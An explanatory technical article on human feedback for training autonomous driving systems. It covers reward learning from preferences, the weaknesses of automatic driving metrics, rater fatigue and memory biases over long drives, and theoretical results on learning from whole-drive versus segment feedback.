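# Human feedback on autonomous driving: why long drives are hard to judge and how short clips make feedback workable

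## What human feedback on driving is and what it is for

Human feedback on autonomous driving consists of people's judgements about how a vehicle drove or planned to drive. Engineers use these judgements to train or test the driving system because some qualities of good driving are easier to recognise than to write as a formula.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran an automatic rule-based score over recordings of human drivers and kept the clips that scored badly. It then asked annotators whether each driver had followed reasonable practice, given the scene. In one clip, a driver crossed a double yellow line to pass a truck stopped in the road, and the annotators called this reasonable. They called another clip unreasonable because the car had driven in the opposite lane for too long. A rule that always bans or always allows entering that lane can't separate these two cases.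 A fixed limit is also hard to set, because how long is too long depends on the obstacle, the oncoming traffic and the view ahead.

### Policies, rewards and learning from judgements

Many times a second, a driving system takes in an observation (camera images, its own speed, a route instruction) and produces an action, which in many current systems is a short planned path. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy and is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded or planned sequence of the vehicle's states and actions over time. A drive is a trajectory lasting minutes to hours, a segment is any continuous piece of a trajectory, and a clip is a segment shown to a rater, usually as video or an animated map. The rater may be a contractor, an expert or a passenger.

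In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. Each step receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total. Driving has no built-in score like a video game's, so someone has to supply the reward.

Developers can postpone the problem by training the policy to copy human drivers, and most systems that go straight from camera images to a planned path start that way. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers do after that stage, explains why copying is not enough. A car that sits slightly off-centre in its lane drifts into positions that the recorded drivers never occupied, the errors accumulate, and the recordings contain few examples of drivers recovering from such errors.

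Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with a learned reward. People judge samples of behaviour, and engineers use the judgements to fit a reward model, which predicts how good people would find a piece of behaviour. The policy then trains against the reward model, which can score far more driving than people could watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with deep neural networks. They collected judgements, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, so the reward model kept learning from judgements of new behaviour. With about an hour of feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip and a car in an Atari game to keep pace with the traffic.

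They argued that people can recognise some behaviour they cannot demonstrate. This applies only partly to driving, which millions of people demonstrate every day. For driving, feedback adds a choice between options. Several paths past the truck may be feasible, and Yang and colleagues frame the question as which one is more appropriate. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected paths. Others use the judgements only to grade the policy.

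### Where automatic scores fail

Human judgement costs money and time, so an automatic score would be preferable if a good one existed. The oldest candidate is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions and those of the driver in the recording. With pₜ for the planned position at step t, hₜ for the human driver's position and T steps in all:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖

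The formula treats the recorded driver's path as the only correct one. Suppose the driver had waited behind the truck. A plan that passes the truck with plenty of room would then get a large error, while a plan that creeps into its bumper would get a small one. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, makes this objection, and its dataset includes expert ratings of several candidate paths per scene. Averaging also hides how the car moves. Yang and colleagues note that two plans can have similar errors even when one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

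Rule-based metrics drop the reference path and run a plan through fixed checks. The benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced one such score, and Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set out its now widely used extension, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). It grades about four seconds of planned driving:

EPDMS = (product of the penalty terms) × (weighted average of the quality terms)

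The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against the direction of the lane, and disobeying traffic lights. Each equals 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation, with ½ also possible for collisions and direction. These terms are multiplied, so a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Among the quality terms, progress along the route and time to collision have weight 5 each, while lane keeping and two comfort checks have weight 2 each. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the two terms that matter most for the truck. Lane keeping is 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the distance covered divided by the distance a reference planner would have covered, capped at 1.

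Those weights largely determine which plan scores higher in the truck case. A plan that fails lane keeping and passes every other check collects 14 of the 16 points, or 0.875. A plan that stays in its lane and makes 70% of the reference progress collects 14.5, or about 0.91. Staying in lane scores higher as long as progress is above 60%, whether or not there is a truck. If overtaking the truck also fails the direction check, that plan's score is halved or drops to zero.

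Song and colleagues tested EPDMS on trained human drivers, since a metric that captures good driving should score them highly. The drivers averaged 0.92 on the benchmark's training scenes and 0.90 on its test scenes. They scored almost perfectly on the safety checks and lost points mainly on lane keeping and progress. The researchers then built 1,166 test pairs, each comparing the human driver's path with an alternative, and one of them labelled the better path in every pair. EPDMS agreed with that person's choice in 41.4% of pairs, less than the 50% expected by chance. This doesn't show how often the metric errs in everyday driving, because the researchers deliberately looked for scenes where it and human judgement were likely to disagree. Sun and colleagues later removed 304 pairs that they considered ambiguous, and agreement rose to 56.5%.

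On that reduced set, displacement error agreed with the human choice 70.5% of the time, but this probably isn't evidence in favor of the older metric. One path in each pair is the recorded driver's own, which has zero displacement error, so the metric should rank it first every time. The 70.5% would then only be the share of pairs in which people preferred the human driver's path.

Cao and colleagues partly fix the context problem. Their version of EPDMS waives a penalty when the recorded human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, so a plan loses no points for crossing a line that the driver also crossed. The formula Song and colleagues print has no such waiver, so some of their criticism is weaker against the newer version. But the waiver makes the score depend on one recording again. If the recorded driver waited behind the truck, a plan that sensibly passes it still loses points,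 and if the recorded driver was careless, the plan can be careless in the same way without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the waiver could hide real failures, since human driving is not always a safe standard.

These scores also have gaps unrelated to the waiver. Xu and colleagues point out that they require labelled positions for everything nearby, which is impractical for a flock of birds, and that they penalize a car for going partly off the road to escape an emergency. Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a car yields at the right time.

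### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

A score also depends on whether the vehicle carries out the system's plan. In open-loop evaluation, the plan is judged against recorded traffic, so the system's decisions don't change what it sees next. In closed-loop evaluation, the vehicle carries out the plan on a road or in a simulator. Other road users may respond, and each decision starts from where the previous one left the car. Only closed-loop evaluation can reveal the slow drift out of the lane that Yang and colleagues describe.

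Closed-loop simulation also takes a lot of computation. Cao and colleagues count 80 runs of the planner for eight simulated seconds. They compared scores that need less computation with closed-loop results across 83 planners. Displacement error had almost no correlation with those results, while a reduced EPDMS had a correlation of 0.83. Adding a second stage, with synthetic views of where the car might have ended up after four seconds, raised the correlation to 0.89. The reduced EPDMS left out lane keeping because the simulator did not support it, so these correlations are no evidence for that term, which causes the trouble with the truck. The closed-loop score is also computed automatically, so a score that agrees with it may still disagree with people.

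In the *NAVSIM* experiments, shortening the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4 brought their results closer to the open-loop scores, because those scores grade only a few seconds of planning.

The same distinction applies to raters. Someone choosing between two paths drawn on a map judges them open-loop and has to guess how the oncoming driver would have reacted, while a passenger has seen what that driver did.

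### From a preference to a reward

If no formula captures the judgement, the reward model has to learn it from answers such as "the left clip is better". Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two total rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip and write R₁ and R₂ for the totals. Then:

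P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

For totals of 3 and 2, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same result because it depends only on the difference between them. A comparison of two reckless clips can therefore show the model which was less reckless, but not, on its own, whether either was acceptable. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

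Training starts from arbitrary predicted rewards and adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the rater's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the rater chose clip 1, and ½ each for a tie. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the clip with total 3, and 1.31 if the rater picks the other. The larger loss causes a larger change to the model, raising the reward of the clip the rater chose. Raters also make mistakes, even when the better clip is obvious, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to about 0.71.

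The formula gives every second of a clip equal weight. A near miss at the start lowers the total by as much as the same near miss at the end, and the rater's answer does not show which moment determined it.

### Judging an action, a segment or a whole drive

The mathematics does not determine how long a clip should be. A person can give one judgment for each action, each segment, or the whole drive.

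Judging every action would give a learning system the most detailed feedback, but at ten actions a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) calls the job "difficult and onerous" because the rater has to weigh safety, comfort and speed for each action. A single action can also be hard to judge on its own. Braking lightly is courteous or pointless depending on whether a pedestrian steps out a second later.

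A rater who judges a whole drive gives only one answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020), which uses driving as an example, treats that answer as the sum of all the rewards during the drive. This is much less informative than a reward for each action, but the paper describes it as likely to be more common in practice. Even to give one answer, the rater still has to watch the whole drive, remember it and decide how much a rude merge in the fourth minute should count against fifty smooth ones.

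Raters can also judge segments, which are longer than a single state but shorter than a whole drive. They can give each segment a thumbs up or down (binary feedback) or a number that estimates its total reward with some noise (sum feedback). An hour of driving split into ten-second segments yields 360 ratings. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips of one or two seconds almost as fast as single states, and that the clip comparisons were considerably more helpful. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human time, although the tasks were different.

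Raters who label segments sometimes still have to watch the whole drive. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the evaluator first watches the entire trajectory, then labels each segment, marking it unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. Shorter segments locate the fault more precisely but require more labels. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the learning algorithm chooses where to divide the trajectory. Segments therefore have to be a length that people can judge reliably and an algorithm can learn from.

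## What happens when a person is asked to judge hours of driving

Suppose a developer records two versions of a driving system, each on a three-hour trip, and asks a rater which one drove better. The rater has to watch both recordings, notice what matters, remember it, and compare the drives even though the traffic was different. Each of these steps can go wrong on its own, and fixing one often makes another worse.

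### The cost of watching

A rater who watches both recordings at normal speed spends six hours and gives one answer. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, raters needed three to five seconds to compare clips that were one or two seconds long. At that pace, a rater would give between 4,320 and 7,200 answers in six hours.

That range is probably optimistic for driving, since those clips showed simple simulated robots and the calculation allows no breaks. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), twelve people compared videos of a robot arm moving cans from one table to another. They took 15.4 minutes on average for 36 pairs, or about 26 seconds per pair. At that speed, six hours would give about 840 answers, which is still far more than one.

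Playing the two drives side by side would cut the viewing time to three hours, but the rater would have to follow both drives at once. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how well people watch for rare events, describes an experiment in which observers monitored three displays together. Their performance fell from the first signal, instead of after the usual five or ten minutes. Other experiments with 6 to 36 sources found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed signals throughout. In their advice for people reviewing recorded footage, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) add that people are bad at detecting differences between recordings and often overestimate how well they will do.

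Fast playback saves more time. At eight times normal speed, a three-hour drive lasts 22.5 minutes, but a two-second near miss lasts a quarter of a second. According to the National Academies chapter, observers miss brief signals more often than long ones, and detection improves with duration up to about four seconds. Observers also do worse when the uneventful background goes by faster. But fast playback also helps observers by shortening the viewing session and putting more noteworthy events into each minute. Most of this research used simple signals such as flashes and tones, so it doesn't show whether fast playback would help or hurt detection overall in driving video.

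Speeding up a video also changes how the driving looks. If it plays k times faster, every speed appears k times higher and every acceleration k² times higher, because the change in speed is k times larger and takes 1/k of the time. At four times normal speed, gentle braking at 1 m/s² looks like braking at 16 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. A half-second hesitation at a junction lasts an eighth of a second. A rater could still check whether the car took the right exit or stopped at a red light. But fast playback distorts comfort, courtesy and timing, the qualities that developers most need people to judge.

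### Attention over a long watch

Most of a long drive is uneventful. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of 20 studies of partially automated driving, cites an on-road analysis in which the driver had to interact with the car only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is once every two and a half to about four hours, so a three-hour recording might contain one such moment or none. Waymo's dataset of difficult situations is meant to cover events with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of driving time, such events would take up at most about three seconds of a three-hour drive.

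People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists began to study this effect, called the vigilance decrement, during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. In his two-hour sessions, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Later studies of many other tasks, summarised in the National Academies chapter, found that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. If the same timing holds for raters, someone who watches a three-hour drive without a break will watch more than 80% of it with reduced accuracy.

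Supervising an automated car is closer to the rater's job than watching a radar screen is. Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton put 22 young adults in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and had them press a button when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously at an intersection, a hazard the automation could not detect. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports that detection fell steeply and reactions slowed. A summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), puts the drop in detection at 30% between the beginning and end of the drive. The participants also found the monitoring stressful, so the decline wasn't just due to relaxing.

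The same researchers then tested 60 licensed drivers, who also had to watch for vehicles intruding into their lane. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports a smaller decline, of 7 to 21% over 40 minutes. But even in the first ten minutes, the best success rate was about 88%, so a rater would miss some events in a short recording too.

The decline also appears on real roads. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four car models both manually and with the automation steering and controlling speed. They measured how quickly the drivers responded to a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance generally declined over time, and it declined more with the automation on.

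In their review, McWilliams and Ward report that drivers' responses to critical events tend to slow during an automated drive. But response times did not change significantly in two studies that asked participants to look for a particular billboard or for red cars. Both studies found other signs of declining vigilance, and searching may have kept the participants alert. The longest drive in the review lasted 60 minutes, so the review offers no direct evidence about the second or third hour.

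It is also unclear how far any of this applies to someone watching a recording. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) compared vigilance tasks from 39 driving publications with 18 features of the classic experiments. On average, tasks that formed part of normal driving clearly shared only 36% of those features, partly because many publications left out details. Only 3% of these driving tasks had people watch videos, which is what most raters do.

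Security camera operators are a closer comparison. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) found in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* that viewers detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Novices and generalists got worse over time, while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. In *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, 42 operators and 31 novices watched 90 minutes of footage, and their engagement rose and fell differently from person to person. Specialised experience may therefore protect raters from some of the decline, but a general pool of contractors may not have it.

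Researchers still disagree about what causes the missed detections. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, discusses three possible causes: observers may get worse at telling signals from background, become less willing to report a doubtful signal, or stop paying attention for part of the time.

Signal detection theory makes the difference precise. Suppose each moment of a drive gives the rater an impression of danger. Impressions of ordinary moments vary around 0, and impressions of near misses vary around a higher value, d′, which measures the rater's sensitivity. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The rater reports a near miss when the impression exceeds a threshold c, called the criterion. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

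share of near misses reported = Φ(d′ − c)

share of ordinary moments reported by mistake = Φ(−c)

The table starts with an invented rater who has d′ = 2 and c = 1, and applies each explanation in turn.

| State of the rater | Near misses reported | Ordinary moments reported by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh | 84% | 16% |
| Less sensitive (d′ = 1.5) | 69% | 16% |
| Less willing to report (c = 1.5) | 69% | 7% |
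| Not attending 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

The three tired raters miss the same share of near misses and differ only in their false alarms. Many vigilance studies record few false alarms, which makes the explanations hard to separate. Two experiments in 1963 led to opposite conclusions, one that sensitivity was the cause and the other that the criterion was. In all three cases, near misses late in the drive go unreported more often, so that part looks safer than it was. Hiring more raters doesn't remove this bias if tiredness makes them all miss more near misses.

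According to *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth found that a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment that the review describes, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Breaks are easy to arrange for a recording, although a recording paused every five minutes is already close to a set of segments. Feedback is harder because the developer would need to know the right answer in advance, which may be possible for planted collisions but not for courtesy.

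Unlike a driver, a rater can also pause and rewind, but this only helps them judge events they have already noticed.

People also miss things and get tired when they judge short videos. One of Lyu and colleagues' participants overlooked a minor collision between a can and the table. Three felt bored and mentally exhausted, and one of them called the work "incredibly tedious". But a lapse during short videos spoils one answer out of hundreds, whereas a lapse during a comparison of two three-hour drives can spoil the only answer.

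### What the rater remembers

Even a rater who notices everything has to judge the drive at the end, several hours after watching the first hour. Giving a single verdict spares the rater thousands of small decisions, but that verdict depends on the rater's memory of the whole drive.

According to the peak-end rule, proposed by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people looking back on an experience give extra weight to its most intense moment and its final one (Alaybek, 2020, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions*). In early experiments, Kahneman and his colleagues found that a film's length had little effect on how people rated it, which is known as duration neglect. They also found that people would rather repeat a painful experience with a slightly less painful stretch added at the end than the same experience without it, even though the longer version contains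 more total pain.

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many such studies. The peak-end effect was large, held up across the conditions they examined, and was stronger than the effects of an experience's duration or beginning.

In its simplest form, the rule replaces the total with an average of two moments:

remembered discomfort = (peak + end) / 2

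Suppose a rater could score the discomfort of each minute from 0 to 10. Drives A and B both last three hours. Drive A scores 1 in every minute except an early one, when a near miss scores 8. In drive B, the car brakes jerkily throughout and every minute scores 3. The totals are 187 for A and 540 for B, so A is much better by that measure. The peak-end rule estimates remembered discomfort by averaging the worst minute and the last, which gives 4.5 for A and 3 for B, so B is better under that rule. If A's near miss moves to the last minute, its total is still 187 but its remembered discomfort rises to 8. If B lasts one hour instead of three, its total falls to 180 but its remembered discomfort stays at 3.

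The peak-end verdict is partly reasonable, since a near miss may well deserve more weight than an ordinary minute of a three-hour drive. It is harder to defend a score that depends on whether the near miss came early or late, or one that ignores two extra hours of jerky braking. Either way, the verdict conflicts with learning methods that treat it as the sum of the rewards during the drive, because they would have to spread the effect of one memorable minute over everything the car did.

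Most of this research concerns people's own feelings, whereas a contractor watching a video is judging someone else's driving. Passengers who rate a trip they have just taken are closer to the people in these experiments. Contractors also have to reduce hours of driving to one answer, but we don't know how large the effect is for them.

Raters could instead respond while they watch. McWilliams and Ward make a related distinction between measurements taken during a drive and questionnaires given afterward, which depend on recall and can't show changes along the way. But asking questions or providing a button during the drive adds a task and may change how alert the person is. It also gives the developer many judgements, each tied to a particular moment, instead of a single verdict on the drive.

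### Comparing drives that met different traffic

Better attention and memory would not make two long drives comparable. Suppose a system yields correctly to 80% of pedestrians, and each encounter is independent. It has a 64% chance of yielding correctly to every pedestrian on a route with two, and about a 7% chance on a route with twelve. A rater who compares the two drives may give the system credit for a quiet route.

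Sending both versions along the same route in a simulator keeps their drives comparable only at the start. If one version lets a bus merge and the other does not, they reach the next junction at different times and meet different traffic. After an hour, the rater may be comparing how one version handled a cyclist with how the other handled an empty road.

Raters also need to know what is normal, and Lyu and colleagues' participants struggled with this even though every video showed the same robot doing the same job. Some didn't know how long the arm's path usually was, so they couldn't decide how much a long path should count. One participant treated knocking a can over as a serious fault until he saw that the robot could still pick it up. The researchers built a labelling tool that starts with varied pairs, marks important moments, and shows how unusual a trajectory is within the dataset.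 In a trial with 42 people, each labelling 105 pairs, those using the tool were more consistent but took longer than those using an ordinary interface. A tool like this needs many trajectories of the same task, which are much easier to collect for a robot arm picking up cans than for three-hour drives.

The last difficulty is combining everything into one answer. Suppose that each smooth minute is worth 1 point and each slightly jerky minute 0.6. One three-hour drive is smooth apart from a near miss, and another is slightly jerky throughout but has no near miss. The smooth minutes add up to 180 points and the jerky ones to 108, so the first drive is better only if the rater deducts less than 72 points for the near miss. Nobody has told the rater how many points to deduct, and two careful people could easily choose different values.

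Some raters may not make this trade. Most of Lyu and colleagues' participants ranked their criteria in order of importance, and all of them put either safety or efficiency first. A rater who puts safety first might reject any drive with a near miss, however smooth the rest was, while one who puts efficiency first might still choose it. If the developer learns only that the rater preferred the second drive, they can't tell whether the rater missed the near miss in the first, forgot a jerky hour in the second, or noticed everything and cared most about safety.

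## How much a learning system gains from one verdict on a long drive

Even if a rater noticed everything, forgot nothing and knew exactly how much each moment should count, the learning system would still get a single verdict on hundreds or thousands of actions. It would have to infer which of them made the drive good or bad.

Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor start with an easy version of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. The system has the total reward for the drive and a log of the states it passed through and the actions it took. Learning is much harder without the log, which a car records anyway. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Fengxu Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan that a learner's losses can grow exponentially with the length of the drive if it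 has totals but no log.

### Working out rewards from totals

The log lets the system treat each verdict as an equation. Suppose that only courteous yields and hard braking affect the score. One drive has four yields and one hard brake, and the rater gives it 2. Another has three of each and gets −3. If a yield is worth y and a hard brake is worth b, then:

4y + b = 2

3y + 3b = −3

The only solution is y = 1 for each yield and b = −2 for each hard brake. Two verdicts on whole drives are enough to find both values, even though the rater never scored a yield or a hard brake separately.

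Real scores vary by chance, so Efroni and colleagues use least squares. Their algorithms find the rewards whose predicted totals are closest to the rater's scores, with a small penalty for extreme estimates. This can separate the rewards for different events only if the proportions of those events vary between drives. If every drive had two yields for each hard brake, the system could learn the combined value of two yields and one hard brake, but not the value of each event. The algorithms therefore choose policies partly to learn more about uncertain rewards. One approach, Thompson sampling, adds random noise to the estimated rewards before each drive and then plans as if the result were correct.

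A system earns less than it could while it is still learning, and theorists measure this loss as cumulative regret. Over K drives:

regret = Σ (expected total of the best policy − expected total of the policy used)

Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps in a drive, and the effect of each action on the state is already known. Over K drives, the regret of the paper's first algorithm (its total loss compared with the best policy) then grows no faster than S × A × H × √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per drive therefore shrinks as K grows, and a hundred times as many drives cut the bound on it to a tenth. So one total score per drive is enough to approach the best policy eventually.

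That can take a long time, and the first algorithm also requires too much computation to be practical. The version that computers can run has a bound of S² × A^(3/2) × H^(3/2) × √K when the system must also learn how the world responds to its actions. The best possible algorithm with a reward for every action has a bound of about H × √(S × A × K). In a toy world with 100 states (S), 5 actions (A) and 100 steps (H), the first bound is 50,000 times the second. Both are guarantees rather than measured losses, and the difference in feedback is only part of the reason for the gap. Liu and colleagues credit Zhang and others with a nearly optimal guarantee for the same kind of feedback in 2025.

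A simpler method skips the reward estimates and adjusts the policy directly. After each drive, it changes the probability of every action in proportion to the drive's total reward. If a good drive includes one rude merge, rude merges become more likely too, and correcting this takes many other drives. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of drives this method needs can grow exponentially with drive length when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

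### Why a thumbs up says little about a long drive

A thumbs up or down is easier to give than an exact total, but it carries less information. Yihan Du and colleagues analyse both kinds of verdict in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. They divide a drive of H steps into m equal segments and give the system one verdict on each. The rater judges the whole drive when m = 1 and every action when m = H. The reward at each step lies between −r_max and r_max.

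With binary feedback, the answer depends on the segment's total reward, R:

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula for a comparison with a clip whose total is 0. Its graph, the sigmoid, is steep near R = 0 and almost flat far from 0 in either direction.

A five-minute drive with two steps per second has H = 600 steps. Suppose r_max = 0.1, and one policy earns an average reward of 0.08 per step while another earns 0.04, for totals of 48 and 24. Both totals are so far along the flat part of the sigmoid that even the weaker policy would get a thumbs down only about once in 26 billion drives. The system would almost always receive a thumbs up for both policies, so it couldn't learn from the verdicts which one is better.

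Shorter segments have smaller totals, which fall on the steeper part of the curve. In the table, each segment earns its policy's average reward.

| Segments per drive | Length of each | Largest possible total | Thumbs up, better policy | Thumbs up, weaker policy | exp(H·r_max/2m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 60 | almost 100% | almost 100% | about 10¹³ |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 6 | 99.2% | 91.7% | 20 |
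| 60 | 5 seconds | 1 | 69.0% | 59.9% | 1.65 |

The last column is a factor in the regret bound that Du and colleagues prove for their algorithm. It comes from the slope of the sigmoid, which is 1 / (exp(R) + exp(−R) + 2) at a total reward of R. A flatter curve means that more answers are needed to detect a given difference in reward, roughly in proportion to 1/slope. The regret bound grows with the square root of 1/slope, which is close to exp(H·r_max/2m) at the largest possible total, H·r_max/m.

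A better algorithm can't remove this factor in the worst case. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound on the regret that every algorithm must incur on some problems, and the bound contains nearly the same exponential. In their proof, the first action decides the rest of the drive. The right action leads to a reward of r_max at every step, and a wrong one leads to a slightly smaller reward each time. The rater would approve of almost every drive either way, so the system struggles to learn which first action is better.

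In this proof, the hard problem is telling an excellent drive from a slightly worse one. A terrible drive, with a total near −60, would reliably get a thumbs down, so a single binary verdict on a long drive can still help weed out bad policies, but it helps little in refining a good one.

The factor of 10¹³ is only one term in a worst-case bound, not a forecast of how many labels a developer would need. No policy could lose that much, because two totals in this example can differ by at most 120. The lower bound also applies only after a minimum number of drives. With 45 state-action combinations and one reasonable choice for a free constant in the theorem, that minimum is about 10²⁶ drives for a single segment and about 3,200 for ten segments.

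Du and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 9 states, 5 actions and 30,000 episodes of 100 steps. Regret grew steeply as they reduced the number of segments per episode from 20 to 1. With their r_max of 0.5, the exponential factor rises from 3.5 to about 7 × 10¹⁰ over that range. The measured regret can't have risen by as much, since an episode could lose at most 100 points, so the simulation supports the direction of the effect but can't confirm its size.

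The difficulty also depends on the goal. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) has the learner maximise its chance of a thumbs up instead of its total reward. Totals of 48 and 24 give almost the same chance of a thumbs up, so confusing them does little harm. But with this goal, the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, a car that had driven well for four minutes could drive carelessly in the fifth, because the verdict would hardly change.

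### Why numerical verdicts gain little from shorter segments

Sum feedback gives a noisy total for each segment. It has no flat region, so a total of 48 can still be distinguished from 24. Du and colleagues assume that each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of about 1. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so for a verdict on all 600 steps it is √600, or about 24.5. After eight drives with each policy, the average gap of 24 would be about twice its standard error. Binary verdicts on the same drives would almost certainly all be thumbs up.

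Dividing the drive barely improves on this. Each of ten segments has noise of only √60, or about 7.7. But to find which policy scores higher over the whole drive, the system has to add the ten scores, and the noise in the total is √10 × 7.7, or 24.5 again. Sixty segments give the same result.

The bounds agree with this arithmetic. For an algorithm that knows how actions change the state, Du and colleagues prove a regret bound of about S × A × √(H × K), in which the number of segments appears only inside a logarithm. Their lower bound, √(S × A × H × K), does not depend on the number of segments. Even with a single segment, their regret bound improves on the earlier one from Efroni and colleagues by a factor of √H. The improvement comes from choosing the first policies so that their drives differ as usefully as possible, like the drives with different mixtures of yields and hard brakes. In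 a simulation with 3 states, regret was almost constant for small numbers of segments and slightly lower for large ones.

Other theoretical work also finds that totals can be enough. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives a near-optimal algorithm for learning from totals when losses can change from one episode to the next. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares totals (outcome supervision) with step-by-step rewards (process supervision). According to *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), those results mean that the two are statistically equivalent for a fixed dataset with good enough coverage.

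*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* proves something similar for a system that collects its own data, provided that a single dataset could cover the situations any policy would meet. But it also constructs rewards for which the number of episodes needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the number of features describing the problem, while learning from step-by-step rewards avoids this growth. The construction uses a problem where the score stays flat until the learner gets close to the right answer, so numerical totals can have flat regions too, depending on the reward.

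### Larger problems and unequal segments

The bounds above apply only to worlds small enough to list every state, which rules out real traffic. Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to linear function approximation. They describe each state and action with d known features, such as speed or the gap to the next car, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The system then learns d weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action. They also assume that the way the world changes is linear in the features. A neural network that learns its own features from camera images doesn't satisfy these conditions, so the results don't cover modern driving systems.

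As before, the upper bound for binary feedback contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), and the lower bound matches it when r_max is at least 0.5 and there are enough drives. For sum feedback, the upper and lower bounds are both about d × √(H × K) and depend on m only through logarithmic factors. When the system also has to learn how the world responds, the bounds are larger, but shorter segments still help with binary feedback and make little difference with sums.

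Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to divide each drive once it has seen the recording. This could be useful, since one might expect a boundary at the start of a merge to give a more informative verdict than one halfway through it. Under their analysis, a segment of ℓ steps contributes this term to the regret bound for binary feedback:

exp(ℓ·r_max) + 2 + exp(−ℓ·r_max)

The term grows faster and faster with segment length, so lengthening one segment adds more to the total than shortening the others removes. In the example with 600 steps, ten equal segments contribute about 4,050 in total, while nine segments of 50 steps and one of 150 contribute about 3.3 million, nearly all of it from the long segment. The bound depends on the square root of this total, so it becomes about 28 times larger. For a fixed number of segments, equal lengths give the smallest bound when these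 exponential terms dominate.

Their simulations are consistent with this. With four or six segments, equal division gave the lowest regret, and regret generally increased as the lengths became more uneven. But the simulations don't test whether dividing a drive around events helps. Liu and colleagues used the same boundaries in every episode, and the simulated world moved to a random next state whatever the system did, so it had nothing like a merge, in which one action leads to the next over several seconds. They leave open whether equal division is best in general or only under their method of analysis. Their theory also doesn't account for human raters, who might find half a merge harder to judge than a whole one.

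### When a drive is more than the sum of its moments

All the results for segments assume that a drive's value is the sum of the rewards at each step. But a rater who puts safety first may reject a drive for a single near miss. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study an extreme form of this standard, in which a trajectory has value 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They prove that learning anything useful from a fixed dataset can then require on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory, even if the data cover every action well.

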